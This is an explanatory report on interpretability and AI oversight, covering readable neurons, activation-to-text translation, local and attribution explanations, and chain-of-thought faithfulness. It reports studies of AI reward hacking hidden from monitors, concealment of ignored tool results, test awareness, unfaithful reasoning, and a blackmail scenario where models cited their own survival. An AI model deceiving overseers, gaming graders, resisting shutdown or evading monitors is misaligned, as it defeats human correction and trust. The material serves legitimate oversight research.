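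Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had forced the network to mix unrelated concepts, a change that added no neurons should not have helped so much. Smaller versions of the network used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated concepts. Cammarata now thinks the neuron that fired for cats and cars detects a V shape found in both, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

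Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. (A neuron has two poles because its positive and negative activations can mean different things.) Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Many neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs began with one, and the others grew out of it. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" as well, and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

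Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against taking the 90% too literally. The figure depends on how many weak activations the researcher includes and on what counts as one job. Deciding what counts as one job is difficult because a generous enough reader can find a common theme in almost any set of examples. A better test is whether a reader can use the description of a neuron to predict what it will do on new text.

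*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a judge model used it to decide whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, a fairly easy comparison because random text seldom resembles what a specialised neuron detects. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that a replacement could have repaired. A good description evidently captures much of what a neuron does but loses a fair amount.

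Researchers outside Goodfire have found similar results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already reported in January that a language model can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders, which removes one of the main reasons for preferring the features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published in November from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, also supports Cammarata's view. It examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model adds the word "John" both when it fires for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and when it fires for the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of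 the cases they sampled.

Researchers have found that facts are spread over many neurons in a model. They usually have to change many neurons before the model gets a fact wrong, although these neurons tend to represent concepts related to that fact. A supervisor who wants to know why a model gave a certain answer is therefore unlikely to find one neuron responsible.

Cammarata's critics mostly doubt that readable neurons add up to an understandable model. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work internally. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be true, just as a person could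 know the meaning of nearly every word in a contract without knowing what it commits them to.

The number of neurons involved partly supports this objection. Tigges and colleagues found they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's experts with only a 2.9% rise in loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons other models need to keep the rise in loss within the same limit. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of conventional models that inneratom-ai tested, though only by a factor of 1.4 in one of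 them.

If every one of those neurons had a perfect one-line description that a person could read in ten seconds, reading the descriptions for one token would take about 39 hours for the smallest Gemma model and nearly 800 hours, or 20 working weeks, for the largest. That is far less than 2,300 years, but still too slow for practical supervision. The reader would also have to work out how the neurons affect one another.

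Evidence from late 2026 favours Cammarata's view that individual neurons have meanings. It undermines the claim that large networks are opaque because their parts don't represent anything people have a word for. It does much less to show that the networks are simulatable, because a person still needs some way to select or summarise the few parts that matter for a given output, and will usually depend on another program to do it.

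### Translating internal activity into text

A language model can summarise the activations in ordinary sentences. Anthropic's paper *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes the outputs of older tools, such as sparse autoencoders, as complex objects that trained researchers have to interpret with care. An overseer without that training could at least read the language model's summary.

Training a model to translate activations into text is hard mainly because nobody has a correct translation to train on. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by translating in both directions. The method starts with two copies of the model being studied. The first copy receives the activations at one token, a long list of numbers *h*, and writes a short text about them. The second receives only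 the text and tries to reconstruct the numbers, producing a list *ĥ*. Training rewards both copies for making *ĥ* close to *h*. If the text left out everything important about the activations, the second copy couldn't reconstruct them.

The researchers measure success by the share of variation that the reconstruction captures:

share captured = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

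Here *h̄* is the average list of activations, and ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared differences. Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. Initial training of the two copies on summaries written by another model brings the score to about 0.3 or 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The text therefore misses at least a fifth of the variation in the activations, and nobody knows in advance whether the missing part matters.

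A high score also does not prove that the text is true, or even that it means what it seems to mean. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, such as one that carries the information in the order of the paragraphs. In some early runs without the practice stage, the text became gibberish while the score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a hidden code in the finished tool by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

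Another check is to edit an explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The explanation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the explanation, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own. When they added the difference with enough strength, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The procedure worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. The result is still better evidence than a plausible explanation alone, because the model's behaviour changed in the way expected from the edit.

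The translations also contain invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation referred to a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme of a text were more often right than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than ones that appeared once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could establish this only for claims about the model's input text, which anyone can check. They have no comparable way to check claims about what the model was planning, the kind an overseer would most like to trust.

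The translator is itself a large language model that nobody can follow, and it might infer something plausible that the activations do not contain. Simpler tools, such as the Jacobian lens, are less able to do this. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the lens as a way to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. It applies a single fixed calculation at each layer, but it does not produce a written account that an untrained person could read.

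### What an overseer could learn from the translations

The translations are most useful when the model's visible output leaves something out. In one test that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the code tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, so a user would have assumed that the answer came from the tool. The translations suggested that the model had calculated 491 before calling the tool and then gone back to its own result. A separate method, which traces how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this account.

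An overseer who saw only the answer would have had no reason to object, since 491 was correct. But when the tool is more reliable than the model, such as when it queries a hospital's records, the same habit could put false information into a report supposedly based on those records.

The researchers also used the translations to look for signs that a model was treating a situation as a test. A model that does so may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which makes safety tests less informative. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if the translation of any of them suggested a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, they flagged more than 5% of responses. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote anything to suggest it was being tested. They also flagged 4% of a sample of real coding sessions, and the flagged sessions were about designing evaluations. The percentages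 can be used to compare tests, but they are not the probability that the model recognised a test.

In a harder exercise, an AI agent investigated a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded it, and to conceal this. With the translations, the agent could find the root cause of the model's bad habits even without access to the training data. A sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. The translations mostly helped the agent connect a habit it had already noticed, such as putting chocolate in recipes, to the underlying cause. They did not help it find significantly more of the habits themselves.

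The tool writes about 500 tokens to translate the activations at a single token, so translating a full response takes hundreds of times as much text as the response itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to translate every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Someone therefore has to choose which parts to translate, and may choose the wrong ones. In one evaluation, the sampling method described above missed most of the signs, even though the model had openly written that it might be in a test, because the remark was only a small part of a long response.

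Individual neurons may offer an easier way to flag harmful text. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked out neurons that respond to harmful text and used them as detectors. These generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An overseer could use such a detector to choose which passages to read or translate, without having to understand the rest of the calculation.

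Interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have scaled back their aim of understanding models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards solving particular safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team's main goal had been to break networks into understandable components and explain how these together produce behaviour. A full account of this kind has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

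Lindsey also says the problem is urgent because models do more of their work without writing it down as they improve. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing the steps in its reasoning text, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning text of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. If this continues, people who supervise AI by reading what it writes will see less of the reasoning that matters.

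Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect a model's activations directly. Anthropic has already used the text translations to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to use them in later audits to check whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. For now, overseers can reasonably investigate when a translation is worrying, but they should keep checking even when the translations are reassuring.

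## Why an explanation may not match what the model did

Nobody can follow a large model's whole calculation, so developers often give overseers an explanation short enough to read, such as a list of the factors that mattered, a picture with some regions highlighted, or the model's own reasoning text. Any of these can be clear and plausible but wrong about how the model reached its output.

### Fitting a simple model nearby

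A local explanation is a post-hoc description of how a model behaves around a single case. The best-known method is LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022) describes how LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the original model on each copy, and fits an interpretable model, such as a weighted sum, to the results. The overseer then sees the features that matter most in the simple model. LIME needs only inputs and outputs, so it can explain a model whose inner workings are secret.

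Suppose a lender's opaque model awards points for the number of credit accounts an applicant has open. Having a few accounts shows a history of repayment, but having many suggests trouble. Unknown to the loan officer, an applicant with *x* accounts gets

*f*(*x*) = 10*x* − *x*² points

An applicant with two accounts gets 16 points. To explain this score, a local method also tests one account and three accounts, which give 9 and 21 points. It then fits a straight line to the three results, and the line rises by 6 points per account.

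| Open accounts | Points from the model | Points from the line fitted around two accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 16 | 15.3 |
| 3 | 21 | 21.3 |
| 8 | 16 | 51.3 |
| 9 | 9 | 57.3 |

"Each extra account adds about six points" is a good explanation for this applicant, but it is badly wrong for someone with eight accounts. If the method started from eight accounts, the explanation would be that each extra account subtracts six points. If it tried every number from zero to ten and gave them equal weight, the line would be flat, and the officer would conclude that accounts don't matter. Someone has to decide how much the altered copies may differ from the original, and that decision can reverse the explanation.

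In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter and colleagues fitted several local models to one curve at the same point, changing only the scale. Some sloped up and others down, and one predicted a score of −10 where the true score was 91.5.

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) calls local explanations, which approximate a model's behaviour around a single case, "locally reliable but globally misleading". It compares them to Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Engineers know roughly where Newton's laws stop working, but a loan officer usually doesn't know where a local explanation stops working, and may apply what they learned from one applicant to the next.

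A weighted sum also works badly when features depend on each other. Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow an example in which no single weight for wings can describe how a person identifies a creature. The person takes a creature with six legs and four wings for a bee. If it has three wings, they still think it is a bee, since it may have lost one, but if it has two, they may decide it is a fly. They will call it a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings.

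For images, the method must also replace the part it removes with something. If it paints regions grey, regions that were already grey will seem to have no effect on the output. If it blurs them instead, only fine texture will seem to matter, because blurring leaves the colours in place.

Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer contrastive explanations, which give a similar case with a different result. The applicant with two accounts might learn that three accounts would have earned 21 points. Someone can verify this exactly by running the model on that case. But the explanation covers only one alternative, which may not be the one the applicant or the officer cares about.

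### Highlighted pictures

A saliency map is a heat map laid over an image to show which pixels most influenced the output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests for these maps. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and drew the map again. The weights hold everything the network has learned, so a map that explains what it learned should change when the weights change. In the second, they compared the map with one from a network trained on shuffled labels, where a picture of a dog might be labelled as an aeroplane.

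Some popular explanation methods, including guided backpropagation, produced maps that did not depend on the model's weights or training data, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). Such a map could reassure a radiologist by highlighting the edge of a suspected bleed, even though a network that had learned nothing about bleeding might have produced much the same map.

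*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that random-weights test results depend on the images. Guided backpropagation also passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. The 2018 result is therefore weaker evidence against particular methods than it first seemed. Researchers still have no correct map to compare with, so they can more easily show that a map is bad than that it is good.

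### What the impossibility theorems prove

SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two widely used methods, give each feature a number for its contribution to an output. They do this by comparing the case with a baseline, such as the training data or a blank image. Both methods are complete, meaning that the contributions *φ* add up to the difference between the output for this case and the average output over the baseline:

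*φ*₁ + *φ*₂ + … + *φ*ₙ = *f*(*x*) − average of *f* over the baseline

Both are also linear. If a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's contribution is the same as it would be if its function were the whole model.

In the lending example, the number of accounts is the only feature, so completeness alone determines its contribution. If the baseline applicants are spread evenly from zero to ten accounts, their average score is 15 points. The applicants with two and eight accounts both score 16, so the number of accounts contributes +1 to each score. But one more account would raise the score of the applicant with two by 5 points and lower the score of the applicant with eight by 7.

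*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two models can behave differently near a case and still give a feature exactly the same contribution. For example, one model's output might rise with income near the case while the other's falls, yet income has the same contribution in both. Such a pair exists for any two ways a model might behave near the case. The proof constructs each model by fixing its behaviour near the case and adjusting its behaviour further away until the contribution has the required value. Someone who sees only the contribution cannot tell which of the two models they have.

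The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around the case and that part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question. It also assumes that the model could have any of a wide range of shapes, which is true of reasonably large neural networks. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model relies on a watermark in an X-ray, and has some rule for deciding this from the contributions. Sensitivity is the chance that the rule detects the reliance when it exists, and specificity is the chance that it clears the model when it does not, each for the least favourable model. Then, whatever the rule,

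sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

The auditor could do as well by tossing a coin, which gives ½ for each.

Contributions are still accurate for linear models. For small enough changes, the plain gradient, which measures how steeply the output rises or falls at the case itself, also gives the auditor the right answer. Real networks might also avoid the awkward shapes used in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets to check. They used the contributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. LIME and the gradient could do better on simple tables of data, but no method beat guessing on images. The image test treated single pixels as features, which is probably a harder test than a radiologist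 would need.

People do draw conclusions that the theorem shows are unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials whose researchers took contributions near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on how well a treatment worked. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead running the model many times with the feature changed and seeing how the output responds. This takes more computing, but it tests the feature's effect directly.

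*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result about rankings of features, and a computer has checked the proof in the language Lean. If income and rent rise and fall together, two equally accurate lending models may rely on different ones. A ranking then cannot stay the same when the developer retrains and also be faithful to each model, unless it leaves the two features unranked. If an auditor finds income at the top of the list, its position may therefore reflect one training run more than it reflects lending.

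### Testing reasoning text with hints

Unlike a heat map, reasoning text can affect the answer, but a model may also choose an answer for some other reason and then write a plausible argument for it. Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 by adding cues to prompts, such as an answer attributed to a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the step-by-step text did not mention them. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes the models as using reasoning text to rationalise answers they had taken from superficial cues.

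Researchers have since developed this into a standard test. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Then they ask again with a hint that points to a different, wrong option, for example by adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to C, since the hint presumably made the difference there. Finally, they count how often the reasoning text acknowledges the hint:

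acknowledgement rate = (switches where the text acknowledges the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

Chen and colleagues measured how often a model's text acknowledged a hint when its answer had switched to the hinted option. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), they reported a rate of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave the test to 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often. Models acknowledged a leaked answer key 79.4% of the time, but a claim about their own previous answer only 35.5% of the time. Reading the text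 may therefore be a better way for an overseer to spot rule-breaking than to tell whether the model is just agreeing with the user.

Young measured an acknowledgement rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young's hints were more explicit, the company serving the model may have updated it, and the two teams judged acknowledgement differently. The judging method can change the rate considerably. When Young searched for telltale words and passed the unclear cases to three other models, the overall rate was 82.6%. When Claude Sonnet 4 instead judged whether the answer depended on the hint, it was 69.7%. For the professor hint, the two rates were 97.3% and 53.9%. A text can mention the professor and then present the answer as the result of independent reasoning, and people may reasonably disagree about whether that counts as acknowledging the hint.

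Some switches may also have nothing to do with the hint. A model that changes its answer for another reason has three other options, and will sometimes pick the hinted one by chance. The test would then count its explanation as unfaithful for not mentioning the hint, even though the hint had not influenced the answer.

Young also searched the final answers for words related to the hint. These words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. This matters to anyone who sees only the answer, as users of OpenAI's first reasoning model did because the company hid the reasoning text.

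Models also produce unfaithful text without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used pairs of questions that cannot both have the same answer, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and wrote a different argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on. The same Claude model had acknowledged only a quarter of the hints in the test by Chen and colleagues, so a model can do well on one measure of faithfulness and poorly on another.

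Another approach is to alter the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short and inserted mistakes into it, and found that models could often still reach the correct answer. In those cases, the answer cannot have depended entirely on the written steps. How much it depended on them varied from task to task.

For some tasks, developers can make the explanation faithful by design. Lyu and colleagues had a model translate a question into a small program, which a computer then ran to get the answer. The program accurately shows how the answer was computed, but not why the model wrote that program. The approach only works for questions that can be turned into code.

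### How training can separate the text from the behaviour

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, which makes attempts that score well more likely. This is a problem when a shortcut scores better than honest work. Suppose a coding task earns 1 point if the program passes its tests. An honest attempt passes 40% of the time, so it earns 0.4 points on average, while secretly rewriting the tests always earns 1. The developer notices that the model often writes about rewriting the tests, and deducts 0.8 points whenever the reasoning text mentions it. The shortcut now earns 0.2 points if the model mentions it, which is less than honest work earns on average, but still earns 1 if the model doesn't, so training will favour taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

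*CoT Monitoring*, a March 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, reports that a small amount of training against the reasoning text made their agents both more capable and better behaved. With too much of this training, the agents still exploited flaws in the grading but stopped revealing their intentions in the text.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's reasoning text as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning text, while features of solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

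If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to about 46, roughly a fourfold increase. A supervisor who tracked only the wording would have concluded that the penalty was working.

This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. But in a comparable Google run where the penalty could no longer affect the text, the mentions stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the change. Google cites this case as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

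A model's reasoning text may not match what it did even if training never rewards or penalizes the text directly. Chen and colleagues trained models on tasks where exploiting a hint earned a reward, and the models learned to exploit it but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Rewards for pleasant final answers can also influence the reasoning text, because the same weights produce both. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes the earlier evidence as inconsistent, since training made the text less useful for monitoring in some experiments but not in others.

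### Can overseers rely on reasoning text?

*Chain-of-thought is not explainability* (Barez and colleagues, 2025) argues that people should not treat a model's reasoning text as an explanation of its answer, because the text often differs from the calculation that produced the answer. The hint tests support this argument. A doctor who wants to know why a model recommended a drug cannot assume that the reasons in the text are the ones that led to the recommendation.

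Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, accept that a model's written reasoning is incomplete, but propose that automated monitors read it for signs of misbehaviour so that developers can block an action or look at it more closely. Models have written things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw, and a monitor can catch that even if the rest of the text is a poor guide to the model's calculation. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. Another OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, argues that for most practical purposes people need not establish that the text is faithful, only that it lets them identify the behaviour they care about.

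The two positions are largely compatible, and Google's figures help show why. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 100 of 1,000 tasks, and a monitor catches every shortcut the model mentions, without false alarms. If the model doesn't mention 11.2% of its shortcuts, about 11 remain hidden among the 911 transcripts that look clean, or 1.2%. If it doesn't mention 36.4%, about 36 remain among 936, or 3.9%. Reading the text is clearly worthwhile in both cases, since 10% of all the tasks involved a shortcut. But to know how far to trust a clean transcript, a supervisor needs to know what share of shortcuts go unmentioned, and has to find that out by some means other than reading the text.

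Korbak and colleagues trust a model's written reasoning more when the model cannot do the task without it. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, in which the calculation for each token passes through the layers once, from first to last. To use a result from a late layer in further calculation, the model has to write it down and read it back. Suppose a model has 60 layers and each can do one step of a problem. If the problem has 600 steps, each depending on the one before, the model would need at least ten passes and would have to write out intermediate results along the way. Planning a complicated cyberattack may require such writing, but accepting an answer because a professor suggested it does not.

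*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* describes how Emmons and colleagues tested this idea on Google's Gemini models. The models often followed simple hints without mentioning them. When using a hint required substantial calculation, they seldom followed it, and they reasoned about it openly when they did. The hint tests may therefore make reasoning text look less reliable than it is for difficult tasks, which include many of the most dangerous ones.

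The argument has limits, which Korbak and colleagues mostly acknowledge. A model might write its reasoning in a way people cannot decode, or write out only the harmless part and do the rest internally. Some harmful acts, such as deleting the wrong file, take hardly any reasoning. A later model may also be able to do reasoning in a single pass that an earlier model had to write down.

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the company's ability to rely on monitoring reasoning text was "progressively diminishing" (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki gives three reasons. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do much more than before without writing any reasoning.

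The design of GPT-6 Astra may partly explain why its reasoning text is harder to monitor. Fortune (2026) repeats a report by The Information that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a method that saves computing power but leaves part of the reasoning out of the written text. Models that use this method generally run a calculation through the same layers several times before writing the next token. A model with 60 layers that went through them ten times could do 600 steps without writing anything down. TNW (2026) noted that OpenAI had not confirmed reports that it deliberately limited what people can see to make the model more capable.

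In their 2025 paper, Korbak, Balesni, Pachocki and others recommended that developers consider whether to go ahead with a new architecture if people could not monitor its reasoning, and that they publish an account of the decision if they released the model.

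## How people misread a model's reasoning text

Even when a model's reasoning text helps produce its answer, a reader may be wrong about which parts of the text mattered. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* by showing people reasoning text and asking them which earlier sentence a later one depended on.

They define dependence by deletion. The researchers remove an earlier sentence, keep everything else the same, and have the model write the later sentence again. If the new version means something different, the later sentence depended on the deleted one. Let *q* be the problem, and let *M* stand for the next sentence the model writes. Then a sentence depends on an earlier sentence *s*ⱼ if

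*M*(*q*, all earlier sentences) ≉ *M*(*q*, all earlier sentences except *s*ⱼ)

where ≉ means "differs in meaning from". The researchers never delete the sentence just before the target, because the model would simply write it again.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out his weekly total. It restates the problem, notes that it needs the total, and writes "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Soon afterwards it writes "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting the "Hmm" sentence changes what follows, and the model's next sentence begins "So first, maybe I should find". Deleting the restatement makes no real difference, although a reader would naturally trace "Each sprint is 60 meters" to it because it mentions the 60 metres.

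### Barely better than guessing

Eighty graduates each answered 50 multiple-choice questions like this one, with four options each. The reasoning texts came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, which had correctly solved 15 grade-school mathematics problems. Participants saw how the target sentence would begin if the right option were missing. The best scorers earned a bonus.

Participants answered 29.0% of the questions correctly on average, when guessing would give 25%. They would get that score if they knew about 5% of the answers, or fewer than three in 50, and guessed the rest. Nobody scored above 48%. People with a technical background or more experience of AI did no better than others, and neither did people who took longer over a question.

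Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's text but only 20.9% on Qwen3's. They would have done better on Qwen3's text by guessing at random, so their sense of how the sentences were connected must have led them away from the right one.

A second opinion would not have helped much. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, and that answer was right about 40% of the time. (The abstract says 42%, which no whole number of questions out of 25 can give.)

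### What the deletion test measures

Levy and colleagues conclude that the story people find in reasoning text differs fundamentally from the model's process. Their data clearly show that people cannot predict the results of the deletion test, but they are weaker evidence that people misunderstand the model's reasons, because some of the changes the test detects hardly matter.

In a problem about a dance class, the model needs 25% of 16 and writes "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4." If the researchers delete the earlier sentence "Let me calculate 25% of 16", the model instead begins "So, 25% of 16 is 0.25". The test counts this change as a sign that the later sentence depends on the deleted one, although both versions do the same calculation.

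Deleting a sentence can also change whether a model checks its work, which could matter to a supervisor. In one example, the model works out the price of 16 glasses and then asks, "Wait, is that right?" When the researchers deleted "Okay, let's see" from the beginning, the model started to state the total instead of questioning its work. Most participants had instead picked a sentence about the price of a glass. A reader couldn't tell from the meaning of "Okay, let's see" that the double-check depended on it.

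The test can also miss a source when the same information appears somewhere else. The 60 metres are in both James's problem and the restatement, so the model can still get the number from the problem after the restatement is deleted. A reader who thinks the model took the number from the restatement may therefore be partly right.

The researchers tried each deletion once, with randomness turned off, so the model always wrote its most probable continuation. If one opening had a 51% probability and another had 49%, a deletion that shifted two percentage points from the first to the second would change the sentence, while a deletion that cut an opening's probability from 99% to 60% would not.

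The test allowed only one right answer per question. This simplifies how sentences work together, but it probably made the test easier, since participants did not have to find every influence. A more serious limitation is that the problems were easy. People might do better on harder problems, where a model depends more on what it writes, but they would also have far more text to read.

### Other ways to find the sentences that matter

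Nobody appears to have repeated the test with people by late 2026, but researchers have measured the influence of sentences in other ways. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) had a model continue its text 100 times from each sentence, and compared its answers when it wrote that sentence with those when it wrote something different. On ten hard mathematics problems, sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt tended to affect the answer more than those containing calculations. This fits the sprint problem, where the influential sentence describes an approach.

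But two of Bogdan and colleagues' measures of how strongly one sentence affects another had an average correlation of only 0.20, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers consider this substantial because the measures are noisy and capture partly different things. Even so, a person who fails a test based on one measure could do better on a test based on the other.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) criticises tests that edit a model's reasoning text by hand, because the model may write a deleted idea again a few sentences later and often ignores inserted sentences that it would not have written itself. The researchers instead had models rewrite the text repeatedly until an idea stayed out of it. In a scenario where models could resort to blackmail, some wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Removing such ideas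 had almost no effect on whether the models chose blackmail, while removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. An overseer who read the text would have good reason to stop the model, but might be wrong about its motive.

The nearest thing to a replication uses AI judges instead of people. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, define the importance of a step as

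importance = (chance of the final answer after the step) − (chance of the final answer before it)

and estimate each chance from 50 continuations. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote a sentence beginning "Alternatively, maybe" and suggesting that it had made an error. The first made no difference. The second led it to a misplaced point and raised the chance of its final answer from about 52% to 94%.

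Only 1.8% of the steps written by a small Qwen3 model clearly shifted the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points. Du and colleagues trained judges to identify these important steps from the text. Of the steps that the better judges ranked in the top 0.5%, 55–60% were important when the model's answer was wrong, but only 8–16% were important when it was right. The text evidently contains some information about which steps matter, but even trained judges miss much of it.

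Many steps in a model's reasoning text may have little effect on its answer. Quanta Magazine reports that Weiyan Shi and other researchers found "minimal causal impact" for 30–60% of the steps in open models. But such results can depend on how researchers lay out the text. In an experiment in *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), corrupting the last step, which stated the answer, cut a model's accuracy from 82% to 29%. Corrupting the reasoning step before it had no measurable effect, so the model may have been copying the answer from the last line.

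A model's written steps can also affect its answer in the way they appear to. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced a model's internal representation of a written step with that of a different fact. The final answer changed to the one the new fact implied in 78.3% of 851 cases, compared with 8.9–12.5% for changes at random positions. A smaller model did much worse on problems with more steps. People's trouble with the deletion test therefore doesn't prove that models ignore the ordinary meaning of what they write.

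### Checking an argument and knowing its cause

People can be good at finding mistakes in reasoning text even if they cannot tell which sentences influenced the model. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked 50 people to look for planted errors in several formats. In plain step-by-step text, they located 95.5% of the errors and wrongly reported errors in only 7.7% of the correct texts.

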